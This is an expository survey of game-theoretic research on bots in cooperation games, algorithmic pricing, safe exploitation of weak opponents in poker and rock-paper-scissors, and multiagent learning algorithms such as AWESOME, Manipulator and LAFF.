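The results also change when players meet only their neighbours. In the model by Si and colleagues, placing cooperative bots on a grid could even reduce cooperation among the other players, probably because defectors next to a bot did well and their neighbours copied them. In *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) modelled bots that don't play but change the payoffs of everyone near them. When the temptation to defect was weak, bots that lowered payoffs could sustain high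 cooperation at a share of only 10%. However, the players' total earnings fell as more bots were added. Without neighbourhoods, the bots didn't affect the outcome, because they changed the payoffs of cooperators and defectors equally.

A small minority can matter more when the players' only goal is to match each other. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) let groups of language models settle on a shared name, then added agents that always used another one. These agents could change the convention among copies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct when they made up as little as 2% of the group, but changing some conventions among copies of Llama-2-70b-Chat required 67%. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a threshold of about 25% for human experiments. Even for a single model, the threshold depended on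 which name the group had first settled on.

Experiments that add bots to groups of people playing dilemmas have had mixed results. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, cooperation in groups of 16 people fell from 65% to 36%, and adding bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat made no material difference. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that a few hidden cooperative bots can help people cooperate, especially if the bots are spread out so that they meet many different people.

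The same share of bots can raise or lower prices in a market. Cooperation between firms here means keeping prices high, which is bad for customers. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used algorithms that had learned to set prices by playing each other and then kept their strategies fixed. In markets with three firms, prices were lower with one algorithm than with only humans, but could be higher when most firms used one. Normann and Sternberg instead used an algorithm that played a version of tit-for-tat. One such algorithm raised prices in markets with three firms but had no significant effect in markets with four. As in Werner's study, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that an algorithm that colluded with copies of itself made markets more competitive when it played with people.

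People may also be slow to react when the mixture changes. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people each play 11 rounds with 20 bots. The less popular choice paid more. The share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% to 90%, so people should have switched to defection once it passed 50%. When 90% of the bots were cooperating, 52% of the people still were too. Telling people they were playing with bots changed their beliefs about their opponents but had almost no effect on their choices.

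Some participants may not have understood the game, because the researchers described it as a dilemma with a bonus and left them to work out that the less popular choice paid more. In every game, the share of cooperative bots only increased. An experiment that ran the sequence in both directions could separate people who are slow to notice a change from people who prefer to cooperate.

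## How to exploit a weak opponent without becoming exploitable

A player who suspects that an opponent has a habit can change their play to exploit it. This can go wrong if the apparent habit was a coincidence, or if the opponent notices and changes. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in two-player zero-sum games, such as rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker, where one player wins whatever the other loses.

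Each of these games has a value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium strategy guarantees this payoff, and an opponent who also plays one can stop the player from getting more. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time.

A strategy's exploitability is how far below the value the worst possible opponent could push it. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the player's expected payoff from strategy *x* against strategy *y*, and *v* is the value, then

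$$\text{exploitability}(x)=v-\min_{y}u(x,y).$$

Equilibrium play has an exploitability of zero, but it may win little from a weak opponent. The most that anyone could win from an opponent who plays *y*, over and above the value, is the best-response gain:

$$\text{gain}(y)=\max_{x}u(x,y)-v.$$

Safe exploitation means collecting some of this gain while keeping one's own expected loss within a stated bound against any opponent.

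### Rock-paper-scissors with a limit on losses

Suppose the player believes that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so always playing paper earns 0.25 a round. But an opponent who predicted this would always play scissors, and the player would lose 1 a round.

The player could limit the risk by playing paper with probability 10% each round and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This divides both the gain and the exploitability by ten, to 0.025 and 0.1. Another strategy gains twice as much with the same exploitability.

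To find it, let *x*ᴿ, *x*ᴾ and *x*ˢ be the player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The player expects *x*ᴾ − *x*ˢ against rock, *x*ˢ − *x*ᴿ against paper and *x*ᴿ − *x*ᴾ against scissors. Against the suspected opponent, this comes to

$$\tfrac12(x_P-x_S)+\tfrac14(x_S-x_R)+\tfrac14(x_R-x_P)=\tfrac14(x_P-x_S).$$

The player therefore wants to play paper as much more often than scissors as the limit allows. An exploitability of at most 0.1 requires

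$$x_P-x_R\leq 0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_R-x_S\leq 0.1.$$

Adding the two limits gives *x*ᴾ − *x*ˢ ≤ 0.2, so the player can earn at most 0.05. To earn that much, the player has to reach both limits, which means playing rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + 0.1 and scissors with 1/3 − 0.1.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the suspected opponent | Exploitability |
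|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% always paper, 90% equilibrium | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Best within the limit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The simple mixture doesn't use all of the loss it is allowed, because it loses nothing on average against an opponent who plays paper. The better strategy loses a little on average against paper too, which lets it win more against rock.

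Raising the limit on exploitability by 0.1 at first adds 0.05 to the gain, until the player stops playing scissors altogether. At that point the player chooses rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time, and earns 0.167 with an exploitability of 0.333. That is two-thirds of the maximum gain with a third of the maximum exploitability. Beyond that point, each extra 0.1 of exploitability adds only 0.0125 to the gain.

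### Restricted Nash response

Poker has far too many situations for this kind of calculation by hand. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a practical method called the restricted Nash response. The player starts with a model of how the opponent plays, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play however it likes. In the paper's example, a player who knows the old version of a program might expect the new version to play 75% of hands the same way.

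In the rock-paper-scissors example, the answer depends on *p* as follows:

| Probability that the opponent follows the model | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Equilibrium play |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper |

Below two-thirds, the opponent is free often enough to balance its overall play. When free, it chooses paper and scissors more often than rock, which brings each move back to a third and leaves the player nothing to exploit. At exactly two-thirds, several responses are equally good, including the one with an exploitability of 0.1.

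A restricted Nash response always earns as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. To see why, suppose the response has exploitability ε. A free opponent will hurt it as much as possible, so in the modified game it earns

$$p\,u(x,\text{model})+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

If another strategy had an exploitability of at most ε and did better against the model, it would earn more from the first part and no less from the second, so the player would have chosen it instead.

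The modified game closely resembles the reputation models of Kreps and his colleagues. The model of the opponent is a commitment type, *p* is its prior probability, and the free opponent is the ordinary player. As in the chain-store game, the ordinary player knows what the other side suspects and exploits it. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, point out that the free opponent will therefore generally not play the original game's equilibrium. If the player wrongly assumed that the free opponent would play it, always playing paper would look best for any *p* above zero, because no move gains or loses anything against equilibrium play.

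However, the poker version redraws the opponent's type for every hand, so an opponent can't build a reputation in one hand and use it in the next, as an ordinary Row does by imitating tit-for-tat. A player can also set *p* without regard to anyone's real belief, raising it until the response is as exploitable as they are willing to accept.

### Results from poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. The full game was too large to solve, so they computed their strategies in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical, then played them in the full game.

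The table shows results for responses to PsOpti4, an early program that played close to equilibrium, and A60, a failed experiment with enormous weaknesses. Each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 36 | 93 | 56 |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −129 |
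| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | −17 | 582 | 78 |

The best response to PsOpti4 lost to A60, although A60 was itself exploitable for over 2,000. The restricted responses avoided such large losses and still won much more from their targets than the near-equilibrium program did. But three of the seven restricted responses averaged less than the near-equilibrium program, so even a cautious response can be a poor choice when the player often meets opponents other than its target.

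Restricted responses were also less affected by small changes in the opponent. Two of the programs were nearly identical, differing only in how long their designers had let them compute. A best response to the first won 75 against the second, while a best response to the second would have won 106. With restricted responses, the gap was 6 instead of 31. This matters to anyone who prepares against one version of a model and then plays against a later one.

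More recent results in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game, show a similar trade-off. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), a response with *p* = 0.5 gained 46% as much against one opponent as the best response did, and was 6% as exploitable. Li and Huang's program checks the exploitability of each strategy before playing it. Its exploitability was 0.15, compared with 2.04 for a simple mixture of best response and equilibrium that used the same data and the same *p*.

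Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, object that restricted responses are too cautious when the model of the opponent is nearly right, because they guard against an opponent who knows exactly how to hurt the player. If each of the opponent's probabilities in the rock-paper-scissors example is within 0.05 of the model, always playing paper still earns at least 0.15. The objection is weaker when the opponent may be adapting, and Ganzfried and Sun mention opponents who play cautiously at first, wait for others to respond, and then become aggressive.

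### When the model is better in some places than others

A single *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In poker, a player may have seen an opponent's first bet thousands of times but its reply to an unusual series of raises only once. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled an overly aggressive program from records of its play. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising *p* made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. For situations missing from the records, the model contained only guesses about what the program would do, and the response was exploiting those guesses.

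Their solution, the data-biased response, sets *p* separately for each decision. One version uses

$$p=P_{\max}\,\frac{n}{s+n},$$

where *n* is the number of times the player has seen the opponent make that decision, *P*max is the most trust the player will ever place in the model, and *s* controls how quickly trust grows. Where the player has no observations, *p* is zero and the player prepares for the worst.

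The choice of *s* matters a lot when data are scarce. Suppose an opponent has played six rocks, three papers and three scissors. With *P*max = 1 and *s* = 1, *p* is 92%, so the player would always play paper. But an opponent who chooses at random plays rock at least six times in 12 rounds about 18% of the time. With *s* = 10, *p* is only 55%, and the player would keep playing the equilibrium strategy.

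In the poker tests, data-biased responses were useful with any amount of data, although records of only 100 or 1,000 games added very little profit. The exception was a version that relied fully on the model after a single observation and still overfitted the records. The records showed both players' cards, which made the tests easier than a real game, where a player who folds never sees the opponent's cards.

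The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. A player can treat a prior belief about an opponent's habits as equivalent to some number of earlier observations. Johanson and Bowling proved that, with *P*max = 1, their response has the best worst-case payoff over all priors of a standard form that are worth at most *s* observations. The player therefore doesn't have to choose a single prior.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

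A player with an exploitability of 0.1 per round could lose 100 on average over 1,000 rounds. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) set a stricter standard, requiring that the player's expected total over the whole match never fall below what equilibrium play would guarantee. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), earlier work had conjectured that exploiting an opponent under this condition was impossible. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that it is possible in games where the opponent can make "gifts".

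A gift is a mistake that loses even against equilibrium play, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy of playing each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who has played rock a thousand times in a row. An equilibrium player therefore never gains an expected profit to risk on exploiting a weak opponent, and equilibrium play remains the only strategy that can't be exploited.

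A player who risks only money already won can still be exploited, because those winnings may be luck. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random in the first round and, after a win, always plays paper in the second. An opponent who also starts at random loses the first round a third of the time, and can then win the point back by playing scissors. The player breaks even on average in the first round and loses a third of a point on average in the second.

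Now add a fourth option for the opponent, which is to pass and pay the player 0.3 whatever the player chose. Passing is a mistake, so the value of the game is still 0, but each pass is a gift. The player can keep a running balance *k*, starting from zero:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(x_t,y_t)-v,$$

where *y*ₜ is the move the opponent actually made. For the player's side, the formula uses the expected payoff of the strategy *x*ₜ, which keeps the player's own luck out of the balance. In each round the player may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most *k*.

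After one pass, the balance is 0.3. If the player then uses the strategy with an exploitability of 0.1, the balance rises to 0.5 if the opponent plays rock and falls to 0.2 if the opponent plays paper or scissors. The balance can never fall below zero, so even an opponent who works out the plan can win back only what the player has gained from the opponent's earlier choices.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested safe exploitation methods in Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game. Methods that risked their accumulated gifts earned significantly more than methods that only chose among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents who changed how they played, all the safe methods did significantly better than a best response.

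### Games too large to solve

These guarantees require the player to know an equilibrium strategy, or at least its value. Jeary and Turrini note that safe methods have worked in small games where researchers already knew the equilibrium, but do not scale to poker in which bet sizes are not fixed. Programs for that game compute an equilibrium strategy for a simplified version, and that strategy may be exploitable in the full game.

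*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker standard, "adaptation safety", under which trying to exploit an opponent must not make the player more exploitable than before. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) similarly measures losses relative to what the player's usual strategy guarantees. If that strategy can lose 50 a hand, a player allowed to lose 10 more could lose 60 and still count as safe.

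Programs for large games also look only a few moves ahead. They usually estimate the rest by assuming that both sides will play rationally, so they miss mistakes the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues imagine an opponent who hears "please let me win" and gives up some moves later. A program that doesn't look that far ahead would calculate no benefit from saying it.

With this method, when the program reaches its search limit, it chooses among a few complete strategies for the rest of the game. The method assumes that an opponent who is following the program's model of them will continue to do so. In poker and the board game Battleship, this more than doubled the program's gains against opponents whose mistakes came after the search limit. The program needs a model of the opponent from the start, and the method does not provide a way to get one.

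### Games without a value

In most of the games discussed earlier, both players can gain or both can lose, and no single number does the work of the value. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, uses the game of chicken as an example, with these payoffs for two drivers:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

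In one equilibrium, both drivers swerve 90% of the time, and each expects to lose 0.1. But a player who follows this strategy against a driver who never swerves loses 1.9 on average. The most cautious strategy is to swerve every time, which never loses more than 1. A selfish driver who expects this will go straight, so the cautious player loses 1. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also minimizes the worst-case expected loss, so players don't have to choose between equilibrium and caution.

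In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the player assumes that with probability ε the opponent tries to hurt them, even if that lowers its own payoff, and otherwise pursues its own payoff. In chicken, an opponent who wants to hurt the player always goes straight. Swerving is better than going straight if the opponent goes straight more than 10% of the time, so the player should always swerve once ε is above 10%. Below that, swerving 90% of the time is still a safe equilibrium strategy.

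Ganzfried proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has a safe equilibrium, though finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the player has a model of the opponent, that model can replace the hostile type, which extends restricted Nash response to these games. Despite its name, a safe equilibrium does not cap the player's losses. With ε at 5%, a player who swerves 90% of the time can lose 1.9 on average to someone who always goes straight. The result depends on how accurate the guess about ε is, much as the result of a reputation model depends on the prior.

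With three or more players, equilibrium play offers even less protection. Ganzfried and Sun note that a game can have many equilibria, and a player who follows one of them has no guarantee if the other players follow a different one.

A player can still cap their losses relative to the best payoff they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, let the player choose how far below this guarantee they are willing to fall and, separately, how much to trust a prediction about the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection guarantees 0, and cooperating first risks a lower total. Consider a ten-round match in which each player gets 1 per round for mutual cooperation, *a* = 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and *b* = −1 for cooperating against a defector. A player who insists on the full guarantee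 must defect in round one, and if they keep defecting, they earn only 1.5 in total against a tit-for-tat bot. A player willing to lose 1 over the whole match can cooperate until the opponent defects, and defect in the last round regardless, which earns 10.5 against the same bot.

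## How to tell a fixed opponent from an adaptive one

A player who exploits an opponent's habit is betting that it will last, but the opponent may have shown it only as bait. No test of past play can rule this out, because the earlier moves don't reveal that a switch is coming, as with the tit-for-tat script that starts defecting in round 50. The player can only decide how much to risk and how quickly to react once the habit stops.

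Take the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. After 200 rounds, the opponent switches to playing only scissors:

| Player's response | Expected winnings after 200 rounds | Expected loss per round after the switch | Rounds until the winnings are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Response with an exploitability of 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

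To stay ahead, the player who always chooses paper must notice the switch within 50 rounds, a quarter of the habit's length. The cautious player has 100 rounds, half the habit's length.

This switch is easy to notice. An opponent who kept the old habit would have only about a 0.2% chance of playing scissors eight times in a row at some point in 200 rounds, so a player who returns to equilibrium play after seeing such a run will rarely do so by mistake. Over those eight rounds, always playing paper loses 8 and the cautious response loses about 0.8.

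The opponent could switch less obviously, to scissors half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Every scissors then doubles the odds that the opponent has switched, and every rock halves them. Always playing paper loses 1 to each scissors and wins 1 from each rock, so by the time the player has lost 7, the odds have risen by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. This takes about 28 rounds, but it costs about as much as the obvious switch. (The player doesn't know when the switch might have come, so in practice it takes somewhat more evidence.)

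A trap is worse when the opponent can predict the round in which the player will start to exploit the opponent's habit. The opponent loses nothing by showing the habit while the player is still using the equilibrium strategy and collecting evidence. It can then switch in the very round the player starts to exploit it, before the player has won anything. A trap can also be worse when stakes vary. If round 201 counts 50 times as much as the others and the opponent switches then, a player who always plays paper loses all their earlier winnings at once, and detecting the switch afterwards doesn't recover them.

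Opponents can also change their play without having planned a trap. Ganzfried and Sun point out that a poker player may seem cautious at first because of the cards they were dealt, and become more aggressive only after realising that others see them as cautious.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

The program that Li and Huang published in July 2026 looks for habits that the evidence supports, tries to exploit them, and limits what any opponent could win from the attempt. It does not try to predict whether the opponent will adapt.

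In Leduc hold'em, the program counts how often the opponent folds, calls, checks or raises in 12 kinds of situation, such as holding a pair when facing a raise. This gives it 30 frequencies to compare with equilibrium play. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for a single check, and a player who recalculates it after every hand will get more false alarms than 5%. The program instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that are all correct together with a stated probability:

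$$P\bigl(|\hat f_n-f|\leq w_n\ \text{for every } n\bigr)\geq 1-\alpha.$$

Here *f* is the opponent's true frequency, *f̂*ₙ is the observed frequency after *n* observations, and *w*ₙ is half the width of the interval. Li and Huang divide an error rate of 5% among the 30 frequencies, so against a fixed opponent the chance that the program ever reports a false habit is at most about 5%, however often it checks.

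The program treats a habit as confirmed only if the whole interval is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then models the habit using the end of the interval closest to equilibrium. For example, if an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time and the opponent's interval runs from 35% to 65%, the program models the opponent as folding 35% of the time, which probably understates the habit. Where no habit is confirmed, it uses the equilibrium frequency.

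Next, the program computes restricted responses to this model for several values of *p*, the probability that the opponent follows the model. Before playing any of these strategies, it calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds a limit, set at 0.15 chips per hand in the main tests, the program discards the strategy and keeps one with a lower *p*. In Leduc, the check takes about three milliseconds, while computing the response takes almost seven seconds.

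Li and Huang tested this on 24 scripted opponents, half with one or two glaring mistakes and half with small errors across all their decisions. Each match lasted 800 hands. The gains are in chips per hand over the last fifth of the match:

| Rule | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the script's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.034 | 11 | Not checked |
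| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule tests an exploit in a few hands and switches to a full best response once it has won enough to confirm that the exploit works. Li and Huang's program gained 6.2 times as much as this rule and kept every strategy within budget. The simple mixture gained slightly more than the program but reached 13.6 times the budget, because half the time it played an extreme strategy that an alert opponent could punish.

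The program still won less than a fifth of what a player who knew each script could have won. It also gained only a little more than the restricted response with a fixed *p* of 0.5, which happened to stay within budget against these opponents. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. The program's main advantage is therefore that its user doesn't have to guess a safe *p* in advance.

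### Why the limit holds against a trap

The confidence sequences assume a fixed opponent, but the limit on losses holds against any opponent. The program calculates the worst case over all opponents, including one who knows its strategy, and changes strategy only between hands. If the opponent is setting a trap, the program's model will be wrong, but its expected loss in each hand is still at most 0.15.

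Li and Huang tested this with an opponent who showed a strong habit until the program began to exploit it, then played the best response to the program's strategy. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, or about 7 chips in 800 hands. Without the budget, it lost 1.25 chips per hand, or about 1,000 chips.

The budget applies to each hand, so the program could in theory lose 120 chips over 800 hands. To meet Ganzfried and Sandholm's stricter standard, it would need a budget that started at zero and grew with the opponent's gifts.

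Because of this caution, the program often does nothing to exploit its opponent. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations for each kind of situation. In a separate test against the 12 opponents with small errors, it exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter. The program won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations in which they made those mistakes came up too rarely.

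The exact check also requires a game small enough to solve. Shen and How (2022, *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*) studied simulated robots, where this check is infeasible. Two programs controlled different parts of one robot, one trying to move it forward and the other backward. The forward program adapted to a model of its opponent, but Shen and How kept that model close to a varied group of opponents from earlier training.

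Shen and How also let the modelled opponent keep learning. This made little difference against a fixed opponent, but could be critical against one that was learning too. They report that the forward program adapted while remaining hard to exploit. Their evidence is that a second opponent, trained during the adaptation to exploit the program, had little success, though a better exploiter might do better.

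### What it costs to test a cooperative opponent

A player can watch for an opponent's habits in rock-paper-scissors without giving anything up, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a player has to defect to learn how the opponent reacts to defection, and the opponent may never cooperate again.

Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, defecting against a cooperator 1.5 and mutual defection 0. The opponent has cooperated so far. It is a Grim script with probability *g*, and otherwise it always cooperates. With *N* rounds left, the player has two sensible plans:

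- Cooperate until the last round and defect there. This earns (*N* − 1) + 1.5 against either opponent.
- Defect now as a test. This earns 1.5 at once. In each later round the player earns another 1.5 from an unconditional cooperator and nothing from Grim.

The test is worthwhile if

$$1.5+1.5\,(1-g)(N-1)>(N-1)+1.5,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad g<\tfrac13.$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of rounds, because a longer match raises the possible gain and the possible loss in proportion. If the players don't know when the match will end, the threshold is still about one third, provided that many rounds are likely to remain.

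A player loses much less by testing an opponent that forgives. Against tit-for-tat, the player gains 0.5 by defecting once and loses 2 by cooperating again in the next round, for a net loss of 1.5. With 100 rounds left, finding an unconditional cooperator is worth 49.5, so the test is worthwhile even if the opponent is up to 97% likely to be playing tit-for-tat. But a player who doesn't know whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat or Grim has to cooperate again to find out, and loses another 1 if it is Grim.

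An adaptive opponent also learns from the test and may permanently stop cooperating, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues. So *g* should be the probability that the opponent, scripted or not, would stop cooperating after a defection.

In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham use the same two scripts, an unconditional cooperator and Grim, to show that no learner can always find the best response. A learner has to defect to tell the two apart, but if the opponent is Grim, defecting ends cooperation permanently.

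They also show why low regret, in the usual sense, is a poor goal here. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat soon sees only defections. Defecting was the best reply to those moves, so the player has almost no regret, yet earns about 0 per round instead of 1. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure of regret that accounts for how the opponent would have responded to different play. But no algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against opponents with unlimited memory. The intuition, from Powers and Shoham, is that such an opponent's next move can depend on the entire history, and the learner encounters each history only once in a match.

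*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about partners who learn. A program that has to cooperate with unknown opponents therefore needs some assumption about who they might be.

### Programs for unknown opponents

Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") assumes that the opponent will eventually settle on fixed probabilities for its moves. The program divides the match into blocks of rounds and compares how often the opponent made each move in consecutive blocks. If the frequencies are close, it plays the best response to them. If they differ too much, it discards everything it has learned and returns to an equilibrium strategy.

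If the blocks stayed the same length, chance alone would eventually cause a false alarm, so the program makes them longer and its test stricter over time. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it learns the best response to any opponent who eventually settles on a fixed strategy, including the rock player who switches to scissors for good after round 200. But the program checks only at the end of each block, so a switch early in a 1,000-round block can go unnoticed for almost the whole block.

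AWESOME is also a poor partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is the best response to any fixed probability of cooperation, so the program ends up defecting against tit-for-tat. Two copies of it settle on the equilibrium of the single-round game, which is mutual defection.

Powers and Shoham set a broader goal in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). A program should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents. Against everyone else, it should get at least its security value, the most it can guarantee whatever the other player does. It should also do well against copies of itself.

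Their later program, Manipulator, meets these goals for opponents whose moves depend only on the last *k* rounds. Some papers, such as *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, call these opponents adaptive, although they include a tit-for-tat script, which never changes its rule.

Manipulator begins by offering a deal that gives both players more than their security values, and punishes an opponent who departs from it. It also varies its moves to see how the opponent reacts. If the opponent seems to follow a rule with a short memory, Manipulator plays the best response to that rule. Otherwise, it keeps to the deal if the opponent has accepted it. Whenever its average payoff falls below its security value, it plays the cautious strategy that guarantees this value.

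Learning the rule can take a long time. An opponent who looks at the player's last ten moves in a game with two actions can react differently to each of 1,024 sequences. Powers and Shoham also have to exclude opponents like Grim, or count only what the player can still achieve after the tests. In their experiments, Manipulator had the best average payoff in nearly every game except highly competitive ones such as matching pennies. But they scored only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds, so the results leave out most of the payoff lost while learning.

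Neither program accounts for how its own willingness to adapt affects what opponents do. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) address this in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* with a program called LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"). They define a fair outcome as the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values.

| Program | Opponents it is designed for | Guarantee against them | Guarantee against others |
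|---|---|---|---|
| AWESOME | Those who eventually settle on fixed probabilities | Learns the best response | None on payoffs |
| Manipulator | Those whose moves depend on the last *k* rounds, with some exceptions | Nearly the best-response payoff after training | Nearly its security value |
| LAFF | Rules with a short memory that allow it a fair payoff, and learners who respond to a settled strategy | Average payoff approaches the best response or the best deal the learner will accept | Security value, unless the opponent gets more than a fair share from its cautious play |

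LAFF's guarantees leave out opponents who demand too much. DiGiovanni and Tewari had to exclude them, because a program that always did as well as possible against such opponents would give other players a reason to demand too much as well.

### When adapting rewards a bluff

They illustrate the problem with a game of chicken:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
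| **Row goes straight** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If Column always goes straight, Row's best response is to swerve and get 0.25. But an adaptive Column that knows Row will respond this way will pretend to be a script that always goes straight, because it then gets 1 per round instead of the 0.625 it would get if the two took turns swerving. A more accurate test for fixed opponents would not help Row, because Column can go straight in every round for as long as Row gives way. Column has this advantage of commitment against a learner because Row's policy is to adapt.

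If LAFF earns less than a fair payoff while following the opponent, it switches to acting as though they had agreed to take turns, and goes straight half the time. An opponent who always goes straight then crashes in half the rounds and averages 0.5, less than it would get by taking turns. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, where LAFF can enforce the fair outcome, an opponent with a short memory can't get more than its fair share in the long run by keeping LAFF well below LAFF's fair share. They also report that, in simulations with a pool of leading algorithms, none did better against LAFF than LAFF itself.

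The refusal is expensive if the opponent really is a script. Row averages 0.125 by going straight half the time, when always swerving would earn 0.25. Refusing pays only if enough opponents know about it in advance and decide to take turns instead. Let *s* be the share of opponents who would do so, and suppose that the rest are scripts that always go straight. If Row always gave way, both groups would go straight and Row would get 0.25. Refusing is better if

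$$0.625\,s+0.125\,(1-s)>0.25,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s>\tfrac14.$$

Row could also adapt only partly. If Row swerves 60% of the time, an opponent who always goes straight gets 0.60, slightly less than it would get by taking turns. Row then gets 0.15 against a script, which lowers the required share from 25% to about 21%. But the opponent has much less reason to take turns, and one that slightly misjudged Row's policy might go straight.

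Both remedies depend on opponents learning the policy before they choose how to play. If they don't, Row loses by refusing and gains nothing, at least until they learn from the crashes. A player who meets mostly scripts should therefore give way, while one whose policy is public and whose opponents can adapt has more reason to refuse.

LAFF treats some opponents unfairly. Against a learner who simply responds to LAFF's past play, it goes straight every time and takes the larger payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) considers a more even-handed learner, which tries to raise the two players' joint payoff when their payoffs are close and to make them more equal when the gap is large. This learner has a reason to resist a bully, but it gives up the extra payoff that LAFF would take from an opponent who always adapts.

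A program that nobody could manipulate in any game would not have to choose which demands to refuse, but it may be impractical. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that a fast, general method of this kind would also make it possible to approximate Nash equilibria quickly and to high precision, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible.
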